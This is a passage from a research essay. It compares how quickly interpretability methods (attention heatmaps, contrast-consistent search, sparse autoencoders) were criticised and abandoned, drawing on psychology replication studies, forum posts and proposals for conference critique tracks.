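It's hard to tell from outside how much each kind of reason counted. Urgency explains why the team wanted to catch misbehaviour soon, but not why it relied increasingly on text descriptions to do so. If a full breakdown of a model into understandable parts had been nearly finished, the recent incidents would have been a reason to finish it. The change therefore suggests that the team had become less confident that the older programme would succeed soon. It doesn't show that the team thought full understanding impossible, or that SAEs had no further use.

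Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Meeting it doesn't strictly require full understanding of models, so the new priorities could even be a more direct route to it. But in December 2026 monitors were still not reliable enough to serve as the main defence, which left them some way from the target.

### Whether the wider field followed

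The decisions of two laboratories may not be representative of the hundreds of other people in the field. A yearly count of SAE papers would show whether the number fell after March 2025, but no such count seems to exist, nor do figures for how much money went into SAE research. The October 2026 review of 138 SAE studies shows that the method had attracted a lot of work, but a total for several years can't show whether the yearly number was rising or falling.

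The limited evidence suggests that people kept using SAEs while other tools gained ground. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts descriptions of latents, added more SAEs and a tool for exploring over 36,000 attention heads in June 2026. It added the Jacobian lens in July and 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November. These releases show what the site's operators and partners chose to provide, but not how many researchers used each tool.

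Even if a count showed that the number of SAE papers had kept rising, specialists might still have lost confidence in the method. The count would include critics' papers and projects that began before the critical results. Google DeepMind's free SAEs had also made the method much cheaper, because a student could study a model's latents without paying to train an SAE. A growing field also attracts newcomers, who may know the tutorials and ready-made tools better than the arguments against SAEs. A more useful count would separate papers on improving SAEs, papers that use them to study something else, and papers that test whether they work.

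Money was still available for ambitious interpretability. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who wants researchers to study neurons directly instead of training SAEs. If OpenAI did invest in Goodfire because of that work, it would be betting that researchers can achieve ambitious interpretability without SAEs.

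## The speed of the corrections compared

Fabien Roger published evidence against contrast-consistent search (CCS) three months after the method appeared, but attention heatmaps went more than four years without a comparable test. The table compares the three episodes, with lags in whole months. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on a debatable choice of event.

| | Attention weights | CCS | SAEs |
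|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | September 2014* | December 2022 | September 2023* |
| First published criticism | February 2019 | March 2023 | September 2024 |
| Strongest criticism | June 2019* | December 2023* | February 2025* |
| Authors' reply | August 2019* | In comments on the March 2023 post | January 2025* |
| First public change of course | February 2019* | December 2023 | March 2025 |
| Ordinary use in 2026 | Specialists no longer take heatmaps at face value, but some medical papers do | Some researchers use it as one method among several, others to read a model's beliefs | Still common, especially for exploring models and data |
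| Months from claim to first criticism | 53* | 3 | 12* |
| Months from first to strongest criticism | 4* | 9* | 5* |
| Months from first criticism to reply | 6* | About 0 | 4* |
| Months from first criticism to change of course | 0* | 9 | 6 |
| Months from claim to change of course | 53* | 12 | 18* |
| Months from first criticism to December 2026 | 94 | 45 | 27 |

The attention column has the most doubtful entries. The wait for the first criticism is 53 months in the table, but only 26 to 37 months if the claim is dated to 2016, when the practice had spread beyond translation. The lag before the change of course is given as zero because one of the two critics admitted that he had once presented attention as interpretable. It is 14 months if the change of course is instead dated to Wiegreffe and Pinter's warning to general readers in April 2020. The reply in the table is also by Wiegreffe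 and Pinter, since the inventors of attention took no part in the dispute.

The claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked on a commercial chatbot dates only from May 2024. Counting from then, the first criticism came after 4 months and Google DeepMind's announcement after 10. Two groups made the original claim, so it is unclear whose reply should count. The table uses the January 2025 review led by Lee Sharkey, who had co-written one of the first SAE papers and mostly conceded the criticisms.

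Choosing the strongest criticism for each column of the table took judgement. The table uses Serrano and Smith's removal experiments, the proof by Farquhar and colleagues, and Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on 113 datasets.

Whichever dates are used, the three cases differ in speed mostly because the first criticism took anywhere from 3 to 53 months to appear. The first public change of course followed 0 to 14 months later. Ordinary use has changed only partly in all three cases, even after 94 months in the case of attention.

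### Failed replications in psychology

The best measurements of how other fields respond to contrary evidence come from psychology, where large teams have repeated many well-known experiments since about 2012. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) covers four failed replications with 23 to 211 times as many participants as the originals. One tested ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next. The original study found a very large effect in 67 participants, while the replication found almost none in 2,141 participants across 23 laboratories.

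The researchers read 604 papers that cited the original studies before or after the replications, and judged whether each one cited the study as support for the effect. For the ego-depletion study, 79% of citations were favourable before the replication and 77% afterwards. For a study of whether facial expressions influence feelings, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78% and unfavourable ones rose from 0% to 7%.

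In 2019, three years after both replications appeared, only 18% of the papers citing the classic ego-depletion study also cited its replication. For the facial-expression study, the figure was 41%. Of the authors who cited both studies and still sided with the original, about half gave a reason, usually that the replication had differed in some important way. The exception was a second, little-cited ego-depletion study, whose computer task the replicators had adapted. More than 88% of the papers citing it also cited the replication, perhaps because that study's few readers were specialists.

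Studies of citation counts have found that failed replications have little or no effect. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by 5 to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3% of later papers that cited an original article also cited the replication attempt. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, also found little sign that citations adjusted to the results of 95 replications from the same project.

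Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to 228 papers before and after each failed to replicate, allowing for the usual rise and fall with age. They estimated that failure lowered average citations from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, or 14%, and that the drop grew over time. The earlier studies had fewer than half as many failures and could easily have missed an effect of this size. But Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers without a failed replication, so other changes in psychology may have caused some of the decline. In May 2026, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, announced preliminary results from a study with matched controls, drawing on a collection of more than 1,000 replications.

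### What psychologists say they believe

Researchers' beliefs can change a lot while citations hardly change. In the doctoral dissertation *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) analysed answers from 1,096 psychologists. Each read summaries of up to three published studies and estimated the probability that the effect was more than trivial (larger than 0.1 on a standard scale). About a year later, they read the results of large replications and answered again.

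McDiarmid compared their answers with those of an ideal reasoner who starts from the same beliefs and trusts the replication. Suppose a psychologist's best guess for an effect is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.145 to express uncertainty. That amounts to 85% confidence that the effect is above 0.1. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The model weights each number by one divided by its squared uncertainty, which gives the guess a weight of about 48 and the replication a weight of 400:

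new estimate = (48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) ÷ 448 ≈ 0.07

The new estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.047, so the psychologist's confidence that the effect is above 0.1 should fall from 85% to 27%.

When the evidence warranted less confidence, participants lowered theirs from 63% to 28% on average, compared with 5% under the model. When the evidence warranted more confidence, they raised theirs from 68% to 80%, compared with 97% under the model. Distrust of the replications explains only part of the gap, since participants who rated a replication as high quality and very similar to the original still ended at 17%, compared with 4% under the model.

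Psychologists who read about a failed replication became much less confident, but most authors who cited the original studies didn't mention the replication. Some of them probably never heard of it. The survey may also overstate how open-minded people are at work, because giving a lower number is easy, whereas dropping an idea can mean abandoning a project. Hardwicke and colleagues also doubted that people would respond the same way when they had a personal stake and a critical audience.

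### Who sees published criticism

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied more than 3,000 letters that criticised particular papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and a family of physics journals. They matched each criticised paper with another of similar age and citation count from the same journal and field. They found no significant difference in citation growth over the next three years, except in one group of physics journals, where citations to the criticised papers grew slightly more.

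In the first years after a critical letter appeared, only 10 to 15% of the papers citing the criticised article also cited the letter. These papers tended to be closer in subject to the criticised article. Chen and colleagues ranked all the papers citing a criticised *Nature* article by similarity to it, and those that also cited the letter averaged the 59th percentile, compared with the 50th expected by chance. This modest difference suggests that specialists are more likely to know about a criticism.

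This could help explain why attention heatmaps lasted longer in medical imaging than among language researchers. It may also matter for interpretability in general, because Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations of interpretability papers published at two major language-processing conferences came from outside the subfield. Many people who cite a method may therefore never follow the arguments about it.

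### Reproducibility in machine learning

Machine learning has no equally good before-and-after study. The closest is *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022). Raff had earlier tried to reproduce many machine-learning papers and failed with nearly 100. He then modelled how many citations each paper received per year, over up to ten years. Papers he could reproduce received more citations, as did papers that shared their code.

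This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence of correction. Raff compared different papers rather than the same papers before and after a failed attempt to reproduce them. He also withheld the titles when he first released his data, so other researchers could hardly have been reacting to his results. They may have found it easier to build on methods that worked. In the same study, reproducible papers also received more citations in medicine, but there was no clear relationship in psychology, economics or other social sciences.

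Lags in machine learning vary widely from case to case. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize-winning 2022 paper on privacy that other researchers challenged the same year. A 2021 study re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some six years old, and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements people had thought. A 2014 paper on representing documents as vectors has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. The 53 months for attention are therefore not unusual, and the 3 months for CCS are quick but not unprecedented.

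### Possible reasons for the differences

Measured from the original claim, researchers took 53 months to change course on attention, 18 on SAEs and 12 on CCS, which is the order expected if heavy investment in a method slows correction. Measured from the first criticism, however, they took 6 months on SAEs and 9 on CCS, even though laboratories had spent far more on SAEs. Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from SAEs only seven months after releasing more than 400 of them.

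McDiarmid also found little sign that personal investment made psychologists stubborn. Among people who started out equally confident, those one point higher on a five-point scale of investment in a finding ended with estimates only about two percentage points higher. Popular work may even draw criticism sooner because more people read it. Chen and colleagues found that highly cited papers receive a disproportionate share of critical letters.

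The amount of compute needed to test a method seems to matter more, but only if somebody thinks of the test. Gradients take little compute, so researchers could have compared attention with them years before Jain and Wallace did. Roger's random probes also took little compute, and he tried them almost at once. Training SAEs took a lot, but after Google DeepMind released its collection in August 2024, researchers could test SAEs without training their own. The first critical study appeared the next month and took its main example from that collection. The steering benchmark AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study used it too. The release probably brought forward the evidence that later helped change the DeepMind team's mind.

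None of these tests settled the matter alone. The proof that CCS cannot distinguish knowledge from other features came closest, because anyone can check it without running an experiment. But the researchers who published the proof had already tried for a long time to build a deception detector with CCS and failed, and they announced their loss of confidence the same month. The dates don't establish how much the proof contributed to their change of mind, or whether it persuaded anyone else.

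In all three episodes, some of the critics had used or promoted the method. This may explain why each change of course came fairly soon after the first criticism, since users know a method's weak points and colleagues can't easily dismiss them as hostile outsiders. It can't explain why one correction was faster than another, because it was true of all three. The critics' history with the method also affects the dates, because only people who once trusted a method can announce that they trust it less. When they do so in the critical paper itself, the criticism and the change of course fall in the same month, as they did for attention.

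An admission by the original authors might be even more persuasive. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013) reported experiments in which belief in a finding dropped sharply when its authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) collected voluntary statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own published findings, which together had 1,559 citations. In interpretability, Collin Burns conceded many of Roger's points about CCS but not his conclusion. The clearest retraction of an earlier view is Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, which reinterpreted a circuit he had helped discover, though the essay concerned the idea behind SAEs more than SAEs themselves.

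The availability of a replacement better explains where a method survived than how quickly specialists lost confidence in it. SAEs stayed in use mainly for discovering unknown concepts, where they had the fewest competitors. CCS had no good substitute for questions that people cannot label, and researchers kept trying to repair it. Attention doesn't fit this pattern, because some medical researchers still prefer attention heatmaps even though gradient methods were available throughout. Convenience, or not knowing about the criticism, may matter more there.

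### Why three corrected cases can mislead

Three episodes are too few to separate the effects of four possible causes, especially since the episodes differ in other ways. Attention heatmaps spread before the main language-processing conferences had a dedicated interpretability track, which Mosbach and colleagues date to 2020. CCS and SAEs appeared later, when more people were available to check new methods. That alone could explain much of the difference in how long each method went before it was first criticized.

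The ages of the methods also distort the comparison. By December 2026, CCS was 48 months old and SAEs 39, so neither could have gone 53 months before its first criticism. A method from 2022 or 2023 that will go that long without criticism still looks sound today and would not be in the table.

For example, suppose researchers publish ten flawed methods in the same year, and critics expose one each year for the next ten years. The true average lag is 5.5 years. Someone who looks back after four years will know of only four corrections, with an average lag of 2.5 years, and will think the field corrects itself more than twice as fast as it does.

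Some flaws never enter the published record. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He thought the research community would not value a paper about it, and he documented the finding only on Twitter. Psychology has a similar gap. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, describe a database of more than 2,100 pairs of original and repeated studies, but warn that it isn't representative because researchers don't choose at random which studies to repeat.

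A fairer comparison would start with every interpretability method published in a given year, listed before anyone knew how it would fare. It would include methods that nobody tested and those that survived criticism, since abandoning a sound method quickly is also a mistake. Nobody seems to have made such a list.

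## Whether blogs and negative-result posts sped up correction

Much of the argument over CCS and SAEs took place on forums, blogs and lab websites. Publishing there first could speed up correction, because critics can post as soon as they find a problem. It could also slow correction, because people can post weak claims just as quickly, and readers who rely on journals and conferences may never see the criticism.

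### How many months a post saves

Some of the criticisms and replies came out first as a post and later as a preprint or peer-reviewed paper. Others exist in only one form.

| Work | Post | Preprint | Peer-reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of attention (Pinter, then Wiegreffe and Pinter) | Between February and August 2019 | August 2019 | November 2019 |
| First experiments against CCS (Roger) | March 2023 | None known | None known |
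| Role of contrast pairs in CCS (Emmons) | May 2023 | None known | None known |
| Failures of CCS to generalise (Levinstein and Herrmann) | No earlier post known | June 2023 | 2024 |
| SAE probes (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Detecting harmful requests (Smith and colleagues) | March 2025 | None known | None known |

Pinter's post appeared at most six months before his preprint with Wiegreffe, and the conference version came out three months after the preprint. The first post on SAE probes appeared about three months before the preprint by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the conference version came out five months after that preprint. A post can therefore appear more than half a year before the peer-reviewed version. But preprints also come out before reviewers approve them, and these posts were only a few months earlier than the preprints.

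A forum post made the first criticism appear sooner only in the case of CCS. Roger's post came out in March 2023, and the first critical preprint, by Levinstein and Herrmann, followed at the end of June. Without the forum, published evidence against CCS would have taken about six months to appear instead of three, unless Roger had written a preprint himself. In the other two episodes, the first criticism was a preprint.

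Posts speed up claims as well as criticisms. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported early SAE results on the Alignment Forum in 2022, months before the September 2023 preprint that followed them up. If a claim and its criticism both come out earlier by the same amount, the error lasts just as long. Suppose one team would release a preprint in April and another would refute it the following March. If both teams post their results three months earlier, in January and December, people still believe the claim for eleven months. Posting shortens the lag only when it speeds up the criticism more than the claim, as it did with CCS, where the claim was a preprint and the criticism a post.

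### Results that might never have become papers

Researchers can also use posts to share results that would otherwise have stayed private. Smith and colleagues described their March 2025 post as a list of snippets they hadn't considered "a good fit for turning into a paper". It included an experiment with four possible explanations, notes on training SAEs for chat, an unfinished training penalty and a decision about what the team would work on next.

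Most of the evidence against SAEs was already in papers. Without the post, though, researchers would not have known that the team behind Gemma Scope was cutting back on SAE research, because conferences don't publish staffing decisions.

Forum posts affect how fast the field appears to change its mind. For CCS and SAEs, the first public change of course appeared on a forum. A field whose researchers post about losing confidence in a method will look quicker to correct itself than one whose researchers only tell colleagues privately, even if both groups lose confidence at the same rate. Forums make only some of these changes public, because few people announce that they have given up on a method, even though posting is easy.

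### Replies in the comments

Academics usually reply to a paper by writing another one, and even the preprint of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply took six months. Collin Burns answered Roger's criticisms of CCS in the comments under the post, where he could accept some points and dispute others. Comments also let readers ask for details that a paper leaves out. In the discussion of the DeepMind paper on CCS, one of the researchers explained the banana result to a reader who thought it impossible. When a reader of the SAE probing results objected that using a single layer for every task favoured the baselines, another participant agreed in principle but doubted that it made much difference.

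These exchanges quickly made clear what people disagreed about, but they couldn't provide the missing evidence. Burns and Roger left open whether CCS probes could track different features, and new experiments on that question came only nine months later.

ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, also lets researchers comment publicly on submissions during review. In a June 2025 proposal for reform, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see these comments and that they have little influence. In one case they describe, an area chair rejected a submission after a critical comment, but the conference overruled the decision and selected the paper for a spotlight.

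### The same channels carried the enthusiasm

Anthropic published its main SAE papers of 2023 and 2024 on its own website, without journal or conference review. The 2024 paper drew praise the day it came out. Critics did not publish evidence against the method until about eleven months after the first of these papers, so in this case fast publication helped the papers' claims more than the criticism.

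Peer review might not have prevented this. The CCS paper by Burns and colleagues passed review at ICLR in 2023, but it was Roger's forum post that drew attention to the missing random baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that conference reviewers have only a few weeks to examine a paper, while finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. Anthropic had also stated many of the limitations of its work in its papers. Reviewers could have asked for a stronger baseline only if they had thought of one.

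The SAE probing study is better evidence that early posts can mislead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cited a promising latent from the study's favourable first version. A month later, in February, Kantamneni and colleagues published their much more negative results. If they had waited until then to publish anything, the favourable version would not have circulated.

The old post now carries a notice, but people who read the original and never went back won't see it. Roger's post probably prevented about three months of misplaced confidence in CCS. The old post probably added about as much misplaced confidence in SAE probes, though it affected far fewer claims.

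Informal criticism has other weaknesses. Schaeffer and colleagues call it "digital frontier justice". They argue that:

- no independent expert checks it;
- it may disappear;
- an author's following can matter more than the evidence;
- arguments can turn into personal attacks;
- people who don't use the platform miss the discussion.

They also say that criticism lacks the peer-review approval a flawed paper has, so the paper's authors can dismiss the criticism until people lose interest.

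The interpretability disputes fit only part of this description. The main exchanges were technical and mostly polite, and Burns conceded points instead of waiting for attention to fade. The worry about permanence is more realistic, since Sam Marks, for example, had to copy the X exchange about DeepMind's announcement into the forum comments.

### Whether academic papers cite the posts

Specialists do cite forum criticism. Farquhar and colleagues' paper on CCS cites a December 2022 forum post expressing reservations and Emmons's post of May 2023. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* cites a post on EleutherAI's blog. It also thanks Roger for feedback, a form of influence that citation counts miss.

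At least four later papers on SAEs cite DeepMind's March 2025 post. The earliest, by Peng and colleagues, came out three months later, in June 2025. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* followed in February 2026, Chanin's audit of benchmarks in May, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* in October.

Peng and colleagues cite the post as an example of the debate over whether SAEs are useful, but they cite the papers on steering and probing for the negative results themselves. This is only one example, but it suggests that the post helped make the dispute visible to academic readers, while the papers supplied evidence those readers could use.

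Citations of DeepMind's post are also easy to undercount because the post appears at several web addresses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* links to the copy on LessWrong, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* to the one on the Alignment Forum, and Chanin to the one on Medium. Software that identifies documents by address would count these as three works with one citation each.

These four citations are a minimum and can't be turned into a rate. All four papers examine how well SAEs work or what they are good for, so their authors had a particular reason to know about the criticism. The many papers that simply apply SAEs would be a better test. Lamsiyah and colleagues' October 2026 review of 138 SAE studies cites the probing paper, but nobody seems to have counted how many of the 138 mention that paper or DeepMind's post. There is no full count for the forum criticisms of CCS either.

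Even a low rate wouldn't prove that the forum was the cause, since Chen and colleagues found that most papers citing a criticised journal article also leave out the criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a critique in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal, of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original paper. They attribute this to the journal's low visibility, but a critique at a major conference might have received few citations too.

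### The proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences create a separate track for papers that challenge earlier research. The field publishes mainly at conferences, but the largest ones have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no established way to attach a correction. Authors decide whether to withdraw their own work, and they rarely do. Journals, by contrast, can publish comments and errata or force a retraction.

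The proposers wanted a better way to correct papers after publication because they didn't think conferences could solve the problem by reviewing submissions more carefully. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had grown about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, and the number of qualified reviewers had grown much more slowly.

One of their examples shows how long a simple error can last. In 2020, OpenAI researchers gave a formula for "best-of-n" sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a second model picks the best. The formula was supposed to give the exact Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones:

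KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

If a model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero. But the formula gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64. Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper bound, which can be far above the true value. Several studies had relied on it by then, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no attempt to check how the correction would change those studies' results.

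In another example, the original experiments were reproducible but the conclusion was doubtful. Several well-known papers had warned that AI models would degrade quickly if developers trained them on text or images from earlier models. Critics showed that these experiments had discarded all the older data in each round, and that models degraded little or not at all when real data stayed in the mixture. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" instead of "Reproducibility" partly to include such cases. The name would also suit the three interpretability episodes, in which critics mostly accepted the original measurements but disputed what they meant.

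Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and important to the field, and whether it addressed a central claim. The researchers being criticised could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Reviewers might have to know who had written a submission, because the evidence could include public exchanges between the two sides. NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 for similar reasons, after deciding that its main track gave researchers too little incentive to work on them.

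One objection to a special track for critiques was that important critiques already reach the main conferences, and a 2021 critique of deep reinforcement learning won an award. The proposers replied that such papers are often harder to publish, because reviewers may not care about the original work or may have ties to its authors. Another objection was that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which the proposers hoped strict criteria would exclude.

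Critiques can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a paper that challenged a defence against adversarial examples. The challengers later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Such errors are a reason to involve the original authors in reviewing critiques, as the proposal recommends, and to be cautious about forum posts, which anyone can publish without consulting them.

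Some of the proposal's evidence comes from interested parties, since several of its authors had written critiques it uses as examples, including some of the work on training with AI-generated data. They acknowledge that each anecdote probably has two sides and that peer-reviewed evidence on such disputes is scarce.

The track would probably not have sped up the first criticism in any of the three interpretability episodes, since preprints and posts were already faster. Conferences also don't appear to have shut critics out, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply and the SAE probing paper both appeared at major ones. The track might have helped more with informing people who use the methods. If a conference linked a critique to the original paper, a medical researcher looking up attention heatmaps would be more likely to see it. But a conference can't add a link to a claim that a company has published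 only on its own website.

### What conferences have adopted since

Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the NeurIPS 2025 track for position papers. Li (2025) took up the idea for statistics that September in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, after finding what he called critical errors in the proofs of two published papers. He suggested hosting the track on a preprint server. No major machine-learning conference seems to have created the track as proposed, but NeurIPS made two related changes in 2026.

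In April, NeurIPS (2026) let authors submitting to its main track label a paper "Negative Results". Its reviewing guidelines require deeper analysis than a report of a failed experiment, and the result must change how researchers approach an important question and contradict a popular belief. Authors don't have to offer a solution. The proof that CCS can't distinguish knowledge from other features would have been a natural candidate. DeepMind's harmful-request experiment would have been a weaker one, because the team couldn't tell which of its four explanations was right. The guidelines give the criticised authors no special role.

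The other change was to make the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official NeurIPS track. Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018 to encourage researchers to repeat published experiments, and university courses adopted it as an exercise. The organisers write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Researchers must first have their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits submissions to studies of work published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. The date limit excludes the original papers on attention and CCS, as well as Anthropic's SAE papers of 2023 and 2024.

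MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, at least four of them on interpretability. Two re-examine the same method for understanding a network from its weights, and one of these won an Outstanding Paper Award. A third revisits SAEs for CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Interpretability is well represented among the 16, but a large conference receives thousands of papers.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critique by Schaeffer and two others who co-wrote the proposal, also won an Outstanding Paper Award. It appears to be a version of the example submission they released with the proposal in June 2025. They are due to present it on 10 December 2026, eighteen months later. A formal outlet can therefore reward critics, but waiting for one would have delayed the criticism considerably.

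### Position papers and workshops

Critics already had another outlet in conference position-paper tracks. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 publicly available submissions to these tracks. A language model classified 143 of them (75%) as arguments for changing an existing practice, such as a benchmark or method. A person who labelled the papers independently agreed with the model 81% of the time. About 23% of the submissions criticised an existing benchmark, and reviewers rated these about as highly as the rest.

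Yang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion to Schaeffer and colleagues. They thought criticism was so common in these tracks that organisers should ask for more papers that propose new directions. The two positions are compatible, because criticising a general practice is different from showing that a particular paper is wrong. The sample is incomplete, since conferences don't release submissions they rejected without review or that authors withdrew after rejection.

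Language researchers also have the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. Topics in its 2026 call include proofs that a method shouldn't be expected to work, evidence of problems with widely used data or evaluation measures, and unforeseen consequences of AI agents. Roger's baselines or the DeepMind team's planted words could have fitted there. In 2020, the Machine Learning Retrospectives series invited researchers to correct their own earlier papers and to document how opinion in a field had changed. It would have been a good place for researchers to explain why they had lost confidence in a method they had introduced.

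There is little evidence of how many people these outlets reach. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the smaller venues respectable but less visible than the main conferences. There seem to be no readership figures for the workshop, and no comparison of how a method fares after a critique appears there rather than on a forum.

### Whether posts changed what researchers do

Researchers adopted some of the forum critics' recommendations. Roger asked for random probes as a baseline for CCS in March 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues included them that December. Canavan and colleagues also included them in 2026, but Roger was on that team, so their study isn't evidence that he had persuaded anyone else.

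Personal contact makes the effect of posts even harder to isolate. Kantamneni and colleagues did their SAE probing work in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and thanked a group led by Neel Nanda. Nanda, who also leads the DeepMind team, was the project's senior author, so he would have known the results even if nobody had posted them. Because the community is small, researchers may hear about results quickly from each other, and the forum may serve mainly as a public record.

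Someone could measure the effect on everyone else by recording, for each quarter, what share of papers that use SAEs compare them with a linear probe. If the share rose after March 2025, DeepMind's post might be the cause, but so might AxBench and the probing paper, which came out in the two months before it. CCS offers a cleaner test because Roger's criticism had no matching paper. If researchers with no connection to him began using random probes between March and December 2023, before the DeepMind preprint, his post would be the most likely reason. But few people published on CCS in those nine months, so even a complete count might be too small to settle the question.
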